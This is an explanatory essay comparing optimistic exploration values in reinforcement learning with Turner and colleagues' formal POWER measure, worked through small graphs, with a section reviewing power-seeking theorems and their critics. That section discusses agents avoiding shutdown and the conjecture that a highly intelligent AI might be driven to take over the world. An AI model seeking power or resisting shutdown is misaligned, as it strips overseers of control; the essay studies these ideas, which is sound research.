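# Do Optimistic Exploration Values Track Formal Power?

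## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the learner, or agent) learns by trial and error how to collect reward, a number it receives after each step. The learner usually starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, so it has to divide its time between actions that have brought high reward so far and actions it has hardly tried. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) sorts the ways of doing this into families. In one family, based on the principle of "optimism in the face of uncertainty", the learner values whatever it has not tried enough as though it brought very high reward, and therefore tries it.

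The principle has a reasonable basis. Suppose a learner has taken one action hundreds of times and another only twice, so it knows the value of the first almost exactly. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the second action may have a lower average so far and still have a good chance of being better, because two trials leave so much room for error.

A separate line of work studies how much power a position gives its occupant. Several writers on AI had conjectured that highly intelligent agents would seek power whatever their goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this conjecture in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They measured a position's power by an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals from it, and proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options available.

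A learner that assumes the best of everything it has not tried seems drawn to positions from which it can still reach a great deal, and formal power is also high in such positions. The question is whether an optimistic learner's values rank positions in the same order as formal power does. If they did, exploration alone would push a learner towards powerful positions, whatever its task. Turner and colleagues' theorems do not cover this effect because they describe policies that are already optimal, and the paper leaves learned policies to future work.

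Some experimental evidence makes the possibility worth taking seriously. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained game-playing agents on curiosity alone. It withheld the score and also the signal that an episode had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. The agents still gathered game reward. Turner and colleagues cite this work to support the point that avoiding death in Atari games helps an agent both satisfy curiosity and win. But in this set-up death was an ordinary transition and play continued after it, so an agent had reason to avoid it only if what followed was boring. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about positions with no exit.

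There is also reason to suspect that the resemblance is shallow. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) examines a bonus of 1/√(N+1) for an observation the agent has already made N times, so rarer observations receive larger bonuses. The agent can inspect a display or keep it running. Inspection yields at most two nonzero observations, while the running display keeps producing varied labels. Over a long enough period, the bonus therefore favours keeping the display running, even though the agent learns nothing about the world from watching it. The bonus rewards variety that the agent does not control, whereas formal power measures control.

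### A small graph

The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action), rewards and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything about the past that affects the future. When there are only a few states, one can draw the process as a graph with a node for each state and arrows for the actions.

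A delivery robot in a small building, for example, can go from the hall into a closet or up to a landing. From the landing, it can go on to the roof or stay put. The closet and roof doors lock behind it.

```
closet  <---  hall  --->  landing  --->  roof
(locked in)               (may stay)     (locked in)
```

In this example, the robot's moves always succeed. It receives a reward of 0.5 for each step it spends in the closet, 1 for each step on the roof, and 0 in the hall or on the landing.

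A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action in each state. The robot has a real choice in two states, with two actions in each, so it has four deterministic policies.

With a discount rate of γ, a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its face value. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains that discounting keeps the total reward finite when the process never ends and favours reaching a goal sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at a distance of 15 steps and 0.84 at 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the process ends at each step, so γ = 0.9 describes an agent that expects to last about ten steps.

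The optimal value of a state is the largest expected discounted reward obtainable from it under a given reward function, that is, a given assignment of rewards to states. For a graph without chance it obeys a simple recursion:

V*(s) = R(s) + γ · max V*(s′)

Here R(s) is the reward of the state s, and the maximum runs over the states s′ that the agent can enter next, including s itself where staying is possible. With γ = 0.9, the roof is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the closet is worth half that, or 5. The landing is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the roof is one step away. In the hall, the robot compares 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the closet with 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for the landing, so it goes to the landing. For any γ below 0.5, it would choose the closet instead, because the closet's smaller reward starts one step earlier.

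The task does too. The table compares these values with those for a second reward function, which is 1 in the closet and 0 elsewhere.

| State | Closet pays 0.5, roof pays 1 | Only the closet pays, 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 8.1 | 9 |
| Closet | 5 | 10 |
| Landing | 9 | 0 |
| Roof | 10 | 0 |

A state's optimal value therefore depends on the reward function. Yet some states are better placed than others even before the task is chosen. From the landing, the robot can stay where it is or move to the roof, whichever gives more reward, but once on the roof it cannot leave.

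The closet and the roof are terminal states, which no action leaves. Authors differ on what happens after an agent enters one. In Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an episode ends in a state that leads only to itself and gives zero reward, so its value is zero. Murphy uses the same convention. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh separate two ideas that this convention combines, calling a state absorbing if an agent cannot leave it and terminating if it ends the episode. Turner and colleagues require only that every action lead back to the same state, so the agent keeps receiving that state's reward, whatever it is, at every step. Their convention is the relevant one for comparing optimistic value with power. Under Sutton and Barto's, all terminal states would have a value of zero, and an agent could not prefer one to another for the rewards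 it gives afterwards.

### The two quantities

Turner and colleagues define POWER as a state's optimal value averaged over many reward functions, with the state's own present reward subtracted and the result rescaled. A state's optimistic value is its optimal value in a model that assigns the maximum reward to anything the learner has not tried enough.

Both are optimal values, but POWER keeps the true graph and varies the reward function, while optimistic value keeps the learner's single task and changes the graph. For example, the algorithm R-max adds an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever and makes every unknown action lead there. Szita and Lőrincz (2008) call their version of this state the "Garden of Eden" in *The many faces of optimism*.

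Optimism of this kind is supposed to fade. The learner's estimate for a state starts too high, then falls and becomes more accurate with repeated visits, so the learner moves on to states whose estimates are still high. This works only if the learner observes its rewards. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes a case in which the learner cannot observe the reward for an action, so trying the action gives it no information and the value stays inflated. In the environments below, the learner is assumed to observe every reward, which allows the cleanest comparison with power.

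POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution concentrated on the single goal of being in a certain terminal state gives that state the highest POWER, even though it is a dead end. One neutral starting point is to draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, which makes the rewards IID (independent and identically distributed). A state can then have an advantage only because of its place in the graph.

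### Three test environments

Three small graphs are enough to bring out most of the agreement and disagreement between the two quantities.

The hub with k terminal outcomes is a starting state with k actions, each of which leads with certainty to a different terminal state. The agent cannot wait in the hub, so it makes a single choice that determines everything afterwards. Turner and colleagues prove that no state's POWER can exceed the average, over reward functions, of the largest reward in the environment. A state attains this upper bound if the agent can reach every state from it in one step and can remain in any state. The hub fails this condition only because the agent cannot remain in the hub.

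The forced corridor is a row of k states with a single action in each, which leads to the next state. The last state is terminal. Sutton and Barto draw a similar chain, with three rewarded steps followed by an endless run of zeros, to show that one formula for total reward can cover both tasks that end and tasks that do not. An agent at the entrance to the corridor has k − 1 states ahead and no decisions to make. The corridor therefore separates having many states ahead from having many alternatives, which are equivalent in the hub.

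The hub with an unopened door has k familiar rooms around it. The agent can stay in the hub, step into any room, stay there, or step back, and it has done all of these often enough to trust its estimates. It has never opened the one remaining door, which leads to a single terminal state with no way back. An optimistic learner values the door as though the maximum lay behind it. The option the agent knows least about therefore gives it the least power, although discussions of exploration usually treat ignorance and power as going together.

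The hub resembles SixArms and the corridor resembles RiverSwim, two published benchmarks on which Szita and Lőrincz tested optimistic learners. SixArms has a central state with six gambling machines, and a win on any machine moves the agent to that machine's own payoff state. The chances of winning range from 1 down to 0.01, while the rewards range from 50 up to 6,000. RiverSwim is a row of six positions in a river, with a small reward at the downstream end and a large one at the upstream end. Swimming upstream succeeds only 30% of the time. Unlike the corridor, RiverSwim lets the agent turn round.

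Over 5,000 steps of RiverSwim, Szita and Lőrincz's algorithm collected about 6% more reward than R-max. On SixArms it collected 10.0 million against R-max's 2.8 million. Szita and Lőrincz took the R-max results from an earlier paper. Both algorithms are optimistic in the same sense and use the same imaginary state, but R-max revises its model only after many visits to an action, while Szita and Lőrincz's algorithm revises it after every visit. So a state's optimistic value depends on which algorithm computes it and how much the learner has tried.

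### What "tracks" can mean

Optimistic values do not track POWER in the strictest sense, which would require both measures to give every state the same number, perhaps after a change of scale. POWER depends on the graph, the discount rate and the distribution of reward functions. Optimistic value also depends on the learner's experience, so a state's optimistic value changes during learning while its POWER stays fixed.

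A more useful reading of "track" is that the two quantities rank states the same way, so that whenever one state has more POWER than another, it also has the higher optimistic value. Rankings matter for behaviour because a learner of this kind takes the action with the highest value, however small the gap. Whether the rankings agree depends on the graph and on how far the learner has got. In Szita and Lőrincz's algorithm, every action in every state starts with the same value, so at first there is no optimistic ranking to compare with POWER. Later, the rankings can agree in the hub with terminal outcomes, while the unopened door is designed to prevent this.

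The loosest reading is that, across many states, environments and stages of learning, states with more POWER have higher optimistic values more often than not. An exception such as the door does not refute this claim. But the claim needs a stated population of environments, because the result may well differ between hubs and corridors. Turner and colleagues' result has the same loose form, since it concerns most reward functions and allows exceptions.

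Nobody appears to have published the comparison under any of these readings, so the answers have to come from the definitions. The worry that exploration by itself leads to power requires only that the average tendency holds, but predicting what a particular learner will do in a particular place requires that the ranking holds.

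## How to compute the formal power of a state

Turner and colleagues define POWER by the following formula, where the average runs over reward functions R from a chosen distribution:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

To compute the formal power of a state s, draw a reward function, find the optimal value of s under that function, subtract the reward of s, and multiply the result by (1 − γ)/γ. Then do the same for many more reward functions and average the results.

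The agent knows its reward function when it plans, so the calculation finds the best plan for each reward function, then averages the values of those plans. If the agent had to commit to a plan before learning its rewards, every state would be equally good under IID rewards, because every plan would have the same expected reward. POWER therefore measures how well an agent in a given state can adapt to whichever reward function it has.

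The subtraction removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control. When only the closet in the robot's building gives a reward and γ = 0.9, the closet has an optimal value of 10 and the hall 9. A robot in the hall can reach the closet in one step, so the closet's extra point is the reward for already being there. After the subtraction both states have a value of 9, and after the multiplication by 0.1/0.9 both have 1.

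Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ keeps POWER finite. A terminal state with an average reward of 1/2 has an average optimal value of 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, and this value grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The weights on future rewards, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ). The multiplication makes them add up to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the rewards the agent will collect, on the same scale as the rewards.

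Under IID rewards, neither correction changes the ranking of states at a given discount rate. The subtraction removes the same average amount from every state, and the multiplication scales every state by the same factor. The corrections matter when the distribution gives some states higher average rewards than others, or when comparing different discount rates.

### Values for small graphs

The values below are derivations from the definition, with IID rewards uniform between 0 and 1.

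In a terminal state, the agent collects the same reward R forever, so V* − R is γR/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by (1 − γ)/γ gives R. The average of R is 1/2, so every terminal state has a POWER of 1/2.

From the hub with k terminal outcomes, the agent goes to the outcome with the highest reward and stays there. The hub's POWER is therefore the average of the largest of k reward draws. The chance that all k draws fall below x is xᵏ, so this average is the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1). Two outcomes give 2/3, three give 3/4 and ten give 10/11. The gains shrink quickly, and an eleventh outcome adds less than 0.01.

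The agent has no choices to make in the forced corridor, so it collects a weighted average of the rewards ahead. Each reward has a mean of 1/2, so the weighted average does too. The entrance to a corridor of a hundred states therefore has exactly the same POWER as a dead end.

The hub with an unopened door has much higher POWER. With k rooms, the agent can reach k + 2 states in one step (the rooms, the hub itself and the state behind the door) and can remain in any of them, so the hub's POWER is (k + 2)/(k + 3). For four rooms that is 6/7, or about 0.86, compared with 1/2 for the state behind the door. Each room's POWER is close to the hub's. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, so at γ = 0.9 each room has at least 0.75.

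The robot's building mixes these cases. From the landing, the robot can stay or go to the roof for good, so the landing has a POWER of 2/3. From the hall, it can get the closet's reward C forever, or the landing's reward L for one step followed by the better of L and the roof's reward forever. The hall's POWER averages the better of these two options over the possible rewards, which gives (16 + γ + γ²)/24, or 0.74 at γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 1, the contribution of the single step on the landing goes to zero, and the hall's POWER approaches 3/4, the same as a hub with three outcomes.

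Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with three states of their own. One is terminal and has 1/2. From another, on the right of their diagram, the agent can stay or move to a neighbouring state where it can also stay, which gives 2/3. The state on the left also has a neighbour, but the agent cannot remain there and has to come straight back. If the neighbour pays more, the best the agent can do is alternate. The left state's POWER is

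(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

or 0.59 at γ = 0.9. It always lies between the other two values, but it falls as the agent becomes more patient, from 2/3 when γ is near 0 to 7/12 when γ is near 1. An impatient agent cares only about the next step, where it has a free choice of two rewards. A patient one also counts the steps on which it has to return.

### Choices that affect the result

Even among IID distributions, the gaps between states depend heavily on the distribution, and having options is worth much more when good outcomes are rare. Suppose each state has reward 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. For p = 0.01, a hub with ten outcomes has a POWER of about 0.096, nearly ten times a terminal state's 0.01. For p = 0.99, the hub has a POWER of almost exactly 1 and the terminal state 0.99.

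Assigning IID rewards also requires deciding what counts as a state. Suppose each state includes a complete record of the agent's past actions, and the agent always has the same number of actions. Then no two histories lead to the same state, and the graph is a tree with the same number of branches at every node. Every state therefore has the same POWER under IID rewards. This is true even when the robot is locked in the closet, because its failed attempts to leave still produce different records, and each record gets its own independent reward.

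Changing the discount rate γ can reverse the ranking of two states. A state whose only exit leads to a hub with ten outcomes has POWER (1 − γ)/2 + 10γ/11, which is 0.54 at γ = 0.1 and 0.87 at γ = 0.9. A state with two terminal outcomes has POWER 2/3 at either rate, so it ranks above the first state at γ = 0.1 and below it at γ = 0.9. The differences between cells in a grid also depend on γ. On a three-by-three grid where the agent can stay or step to an adjacent cell, POWER for γ near 0 is 3/4 in a corner, 4/5 at the middle of an edge and 5/6 in the centre, because it depends on the number of cells within one step. As γ approaches 1, POWER approaches 9/10 in all nine cells. In a maze, a very impatient agent has about the same POWER at every junction, while a patient agent has the most POWER in the few cells closest to everything else.

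Exact calculation is practical only for small environments. Turner and colleagues published a program that does it for small deterministic ones with uniform IID rewards. For larger environments, one can sample reward functions, solve each by value iteration (applying the recursion for V* repeatedly until the values settle) and average the results. With rewards between 0 and 1, ten thousand samples give a standard error of at most 0.005. Even an error that small can affect a ranking, because adjacent cells of the grid differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Using the same sampled reward functions for every state makes the ranking more reliable, because much of the error cancels. This requires no extra computation, since value iteration finds the values of all states at once.

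### Comparing states under most distributions

Because POWER depends on the distribution, Turner and colleagues look for comparisons that hold for "most" distributions. They take any distribution, reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way, and call the resulting set of distributions an orbit. State A has more POWER than state B for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give A strictly more POWER than B as give B strictly more than A.

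A distribution may consist of a single reward function, such as the one in the robot's first task, where the roof has reward 1, the closet 0.5, and the hall and landing 0. There are twelve ways to assign these four rewards to the four states. The closet's POWER is its own reward, and the landing's is the larger of its own reward and the roof's. The landing has more POWER than the closet in eight of the twelve assignments and less in the other four.

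Whatever the reward values are, at least as many assignments favour the landing as favour the closet. If the closet has a higher reward than both the landing and the roof, swapping the rewards of the closet and the landing gives the landing the highest reward of the three. The swap therefore pairs each assignment that favours the closet with one that favours the landing.

The general condition uses what Turner and colleagues call visit distributions, which record how much discounted time the agent spends in each state under a given policy. A visit distribution is useful if some reward function makes it the unique best. Suppose swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every useful visit distribution available from one state into one available from another. The second state's options then "contain a copy" of the first's, and the second state has at least as much POWER for most distributions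 over reward functions. For example, swapping the labels "closet" and "landing" turns staying in the closet into staying on the landing, and the agent can also reach the roof from the landing.

For IID rewards the orbit has only one member, since reassigning identical and independent rewards changes nothing. The comparison then holds outright.

Ranking many states this way has two limitations. The count gives every reassignment equal weight, although some may be much more likely than others in practice, as Turner and colleagues note. The results also compare only two states at a time. In their example, most distributions give the left state at least as much POWER as the terminal state, and most give the right state at least as much as the left, but these need not be the same distributions. The theorem therefore does not show that most distributions put all three states in that order.

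### More POWER, but optimal less often

An action's optimality probability is the probability that it is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function. In the robot's building with uniform IID rewards, going from the hall to the landing has an optimality probability of (3 + γ)/6, or 0.65 at γ = 0.9. The landing also has more POWER than the closet, so both measures rank it higher.

An action that leads to higher POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give a small environment where, as γ approaches 1, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and has an optimality probability of 1/3, while another leads to a POWER of 2/3 and has an optimality probability of 2/3. Adding a one-way hatch from the closet to the landing in the robot's building produces the same four numbers.

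```
hall ---> closet  (may stay)
  |          |
  |          v  hatch
  +-----> landing (may stay) ---> roof (locked in)
```

| Uniform IID rewards | Closet, γ = 0.9 | Landing, γ = 0.9 | Closet, γ near 1 | Landing, γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POWER without the hatch | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| POWER with the hatch | 0.74 | 0.67 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Probability that entering it from the hall is optimal, with or without the hatch | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

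The hatch gives the closet more POWER than the landing because a robot in the closet can now choose among three places to end up. But it doesn't change what an optimal robot does in the hall under any reward function. If the closet gives the most reward in the long run, the robot would go there even without the hatch. If the landing or the roof is better, going through the closet only delays the robot by a step. The same reasoning holds for every γ above 0, so the disagreement doesn't occur only in the limit.

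Turner and colleagues explain the difference by comparing POWER to a mean and optimality probability to a median. With the hatch, the robot loses a little by choosing the closet under about two thirds of reward functions and gains a lot under the rest. Their theorem about optimal actions does apply to the original building, where the routes through the closet and the landing never meet. They suggest that forks like this are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible.

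Even if a learner's values ranked states exactly as POWER does, the learner would not always take the actions that are optimal for most reward functions.

### What the theorems establish

Critics of these theorems have mostly questioned how well they support predictions about real agents. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) objects that the theorems assume a particular kind of environment and an agent whose goal is a discounted sum of rewards. He uses finite decision trees and an agent that maximizes the expected utility of the final outcome. In the simplest of his four definitions of power, one position gives more power than another if the agent can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that it could from the other position, and at least one more.

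Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is then strictly more likely to choose the more powerful position. The result holds for any way of generating goals that treats outcomes symmetrically, rules out no pattern of preferences, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. If the additional distributions extend the old ones in every direction, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

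His setting reverses the result for the hatch. Suppose only the place where the robot ends up matters, and a robot with two equally good routes picks one at random. When the closet is the best place, the robot enters it. Otherwise both routes are equally good, and the robot enters the closet half the time. The closet's share is 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, up from 1/3. The only change is that the extra step no longer counts against a route, however little it counted before.

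Tarsney also proves a result that bears directly on POWER. No complete ranking of positions can predict in every case which of two positions a randomly generated agent is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with four outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, and each of the other three then has probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 has an expected value of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0 has an expected value of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second.

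Treating the outcomes as terminal states, we derive a POWER of 0.6 for both positions under uniform IID rewards. The tie depends on the uniform distribution and the number of outcomes; with more than four outcomes, the second position has more POWER. POWER ranks every pair of states once the reward distribution and discount rate are fixed, but treating all outcomes alike is not enough to determine the ranking.

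The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about AI systems from such results. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) raised five challenges to the leading theorems, and Tarsney wrote partly in response. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) concentrates on the work of Turner and colleagues. Thorstad is not surprised that agents would seek POWER, since having more of it means being better placed to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales. Arguments about catastrophe depend on the claim that many agents would pursue power so far as to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that this does not follow from agents avoiding shutdown and keeping their options open.

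Thorstad also objects to the counting of states. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it. By Turner and colleagues' theorem, most reward functions now favour going there. In the robot's building, dividing the closet into three interchangeable corners, with free movement between them, is enough to raise its POWER from 1/2 to 3/4, above the landing's 2/3. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If agents would instead see that its states are all much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to their behaviour, and the argument that they avoid shutdown also loses its support.

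Tarsney's simplest definition is a good partial reply because it involves no relabelling or counting of states. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which leads to roughly what would have happened if it had been destroyed. Survival therefore adds possibilities without removing any, however finely one divides the states. Tarsney acknowledges that this is an idealization. The definition also ranks few real choices, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, entering Dreamland means giving up the rooms outside, so the definition doesn't rank entering above or below staying out.

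Thorstad's remaining objection is harder to answer. If an agent's values favour shutdown, most reassignments of those values would make it avoid shutdown, but this does not show that the agent could easily have had any of the reassigned values. Thorstad gives the example of a person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Listing more crimes that the person could commit does not make them more likely to be a criminal. Which values an agent is likely to have depends on how it acquires them, and the theorems do not model this. Tarsney concedes the point for his own results, since he gives no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be anything close to random.

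He does think power-seeking is easier to predict for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any expected-utility maximizer would want such power unless the downsides were very large or the agent's prospects were already very good. He expects the theorems to predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

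Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), goes much further and predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. It also extends the theorems beyond optimal policies to many other decision procedures. But as *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, Turner has since argued that trained policies don't optimize reward. If so, a state's POWER measures what an agent could achieve from that state, and we can infer little from it alone about what training will lead an agent to do.

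## How to compute an optimistic exploration value

Computing POWER requires the true graph, which a learner doesn't have at the start, but computing an optimistic value requires only a record of what the learner has tried and an upper limit, R_max, on the reward for a single step. No state can be worth more than receiving R_max at every step forever, which is worth R_max + γR_max + γ²R_max + … = R_max/(1 − γ). The examples below use R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9 unless stated otherwise, so this maximum value is 10.

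The simplest way to use the ceiling is in Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values. The action value Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q-learning has no model of where actions lead. After each step it moves the value of the action just taken part of the way, by a fraction α, towards what the step suggests it is worth:

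Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received and s′ is the state reached. With optimistic initial values, every table entry starts at the ceiling and falls only when the learner takes the corresponding action.

Optimistic values fall slowly when there is no reward, because each update uses only the value of the next state. Suppose a learner walks down the ten-state corridor, finds no reward, and stays once in the last state. Even with α = 1, every action value in the corridor is then 9, because the next state's value was still 10 at each update. A second walk from the entrance lowers them all to 8.1. After ten walks they are still at 3.5, even though the learner had seen the whole corridor on the first walk.

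### R-max

*R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) puts the optimism into a model of the environment. Its algorithm is for games against an opponent, and a Markov decision process is the special case in which the opponent has only one action. The original version maximizes average reward over a fixed number of steps. The discounted version below follows the pseudocode in *V-MAX* (Rao and Whiteson, 2012). It needs a threshold m, the number of trials after which the learner trusts its estimates for an action.

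1. Add an imaginary state to the model. Every action there pays R_max and leads back to the same state.
2. Mark every action in every real state as unknown. In the model, an unknown action pays R_max and leads to the imaginary state.
3. Solve the model by value iteration.
4. Take the action with the highest value in the current state, and record the reward and the next state. Repeat this step until some action in some state reaches m trials.
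5. Mark that action as known. Replace its reward in the model with the average reward observed, and its transition probabilities with the observed frequencies. Return to step 3.

The learner always follows the best plan in its model. That plan either earns close to the best real reward or leads to an unknown action, so the learner never has to decide between exploring and exploiting. Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the learner always knows which state it is in and knows R_max in advance, though they believe they could drop the second assumption.

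The imaginary state is convenient but not necessary. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (Fung, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version without it, in which an unknown action leaves the agent in the same state and gives the maximum reward every time. An unknown action is worth 10 in both versions.

### Favourable models and bonuses

R-max does not use the data on an action until the m-th trial, and then treats the estimates from it as exact. UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, uses partial knowledge. *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) describes its three steps. The learner collects all the models that are statistically plausible given its data, which very probably include the true one. It then finds the policy with the highest average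 reward in any of these models. It follows this policy until it has doubled the number of trials of some action in some state, and then starts again with the new data.

No data constrain an untried action, so in the most favourable model it gives the maximum reward and returns the agent to the same state. This makes it worth 10, as in R-max. Uncertainty also raises the value of an action with a few trials, because the most favourable model can still have some probability shifted towards the best state. The possible shift shrinks as trials accumulate.

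To rank states, UCRL2 must be changed to use discounted values in the most favourable model. It normally maximizes long-run average reward, and Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that the best average is the same from every starting state if the agent can always get from any state to any other.

A simpler way to use partial knowledge is to add a bonus to the reward. *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes* (Strehl and Littman, 2008) starts from a row of slot machines with unknown payoffs. The player computes a confidence interval for each machine's average payoff and plays the machine whose interval has the highest upper bound. If that interval is narrow, the machine is nearly as good as the best one, and if it is wide, playing the machine gives the player information.

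Their method MBIE extends this idea to Markov decision processes. Its variant MBIE-EB adds β/√n to the estimated reward of an action tried n times, where β controls the amount of exploration, and then solves the model as usual. Such bonuses supplement the task's own reward, and Amin and colleagues distinguish them from "intrinsically motivated" exploration, which ignores the task's reward.

MBIE-EB plans as if each bonus were permanent, although the real bonus shrinks with every trial. If every action has been tried n times without reward, every state therefore has the same value, β/(√n · (1 − γ)), which is the discounted sum of a bonus of β/√n at every step. With β = 1, n = 4 and γ = 0.9, that value is 5, whether the state is a dead end or a hub.

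### A separate exploration value

None of these procedures shows how much of a state's value comes from known rewards and how much from optimism. Szita and Lőrincz keep the two separate in their optimistic initial model algorithm.

They begin with a problem. High starting values have little effect on a learner that plans with a model, because value iteration forgets its starting values if it runs until they settle. Stopping early preserves the optimism but also stops real rewards from spreading through the model. So they put the optimism into the trial counts instead. The model starts as though the learner had already taken every action once and landed in the "Garden of Eden", the imaginary state. After k real trials of an action, this imaginary trial has a weight of 1/(k + 1) in the estimated transition probabilities P̂. The algorithm then updates two values for each action:

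Q_r(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′) · [R̂(s′) + γ · Q_r(s′, a′)]

Q_e(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′) · γ · Q_e(s′, a′) + P̂(Eden) · R_max/(1 − γ)

Each sum runs over the real states s′ that the action may lead to, and R̂(s′) is the average reward observed when moving there. Q_r contains only rewards the learner has seen, with the hypothetical reward from the Garden of Eden kept separately in Q_e. The learner takes the action with the highest Q_r + Q_e, and a′ is the action it would take in s′ by the same rule.

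For a robot locked in the closet, where staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step, the true value is 5. Before its first stay, the robot has Q_r = 0 and Q_e = 10. After 9 stays, Q_r is 2.4 and Q_e is 5.3, for a total of 7.6. After 99 stays, Q_r is 4.5 and Q_e is 0.9, for a total of 5.5.

Q_e still depends on the task. It counts only the unknowns along the route the learner would take, and because a′ maximizes the total, a good known reward can lead that route away from other unknowns. Setting all known rewards to zero removes this influence and leaves only the exploration value.

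### Distance to the nearest unknown

Before any experience, every state has the same optimistic value, R_max/(1 − γ), as Szita and Lőrincz note for their initial model. The graph does not affect these values yet because the learner has no information about it.

What happens later is easiest to derive for R-max, with known moves that always succeed and known rewards of zero. A state with an unknown action is worth 10, because the model sends that action to the imaginary state. A state without one is worth γ times the best state it leads to. One step from an unknown action the value is therefore 9, and two steps away it is 8.1. In general a state's value is

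γᵈ · R_max/(1 − γ)

where d is the number of known steps the agent must take before it can try the nearest unknown action. If it can reach no unknown action, the value is 0.

Suppose the robot has explored its building thoroughly except for the door to the roof, and has found no rewards. The landing is worth 10 and the hall 9. The closet is worth 0 because the robot knows it cannot leave. The roof is also worth 10 because the robot has never tried staying there.

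The value depends only on the distance to the nearest unknown, not on the number of unknowns. A state with a hundred untried doors has the same value as a state with one because, in the model, opening any untried door yields the maximum reward forever, and opening a second can't increase that.

The hub with ten terminal outcomes and the ten-state corridor show the effect. Both end in dead ends, so the learner has to start again after each attempt. "Knowing" an outcome here means knowing how to reach it and what happens if the learner stays there.

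| What the learner knows | Value of the hub | Value of the corridor's entrance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 |
| One outcome, or the first move | 10 | 9 |
| Nine outcomes, or all nine moves | 10 | 3.9 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 |

The hub keeps its full value until the learner has tried every door. The corridor entrance loses a tenth of its value with each move the learner learns, because the nearest unknown move is then farther away.

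The robot compares known rewards with the optimistic values of unknown actions. In its building, a closet that gives a reward of 0.5 per step is worth 4.5 from the hall. A robot in the hall would choose an unknown action seven known steps away, worth 4.8, over the closet, but it would choose the closet over an unknown action eight known steps away, worth 4.3.

A low chance of reaching an untried action reduces the value, just as extra distance does. Suppose a slot machine is known to win 1% of the time, and a win moves the agent to a room where it has not tried any actions. At γ = 0.95, standing at the machine is worth 16% of the ceiling. That is about the same as being 36 steps from an untried action, with every step certain to succeed.

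### First-visit bonuses

A first-visit bonus gives the agent an extra reward of 1 the first time it enters a state, so the total bonus does count the unknown states it visits. To keep earning bonuses, the agent has to move on to the next new state. The values below are derived for an agent that knows the graph, receives each bonus on entry, and gets no other rewards.

From a hub with ten new terminal outcomes, the agent can enter only one, so the first-visit value is 1. An agent about to enter a corridor of ten new states collects ten bonuses, one per step:

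1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.5

Both agents have ten new states ahead of them, and R-max would give both a value of 10 if they had not yet tried any actions. As γ approaches 1, the corridor's first-visit value approaches 10 while the hub's stays at 1. The bonus therefore measures how many new states lie along a single route and how soon the agent reaches them.

The hub's value rises to 4.6 if the agent can step back from each outcome, because it then collects a bonus on every other step. This is still less than the corridor's 6.5, because the remaining steps return the agent to a state it has already seen.

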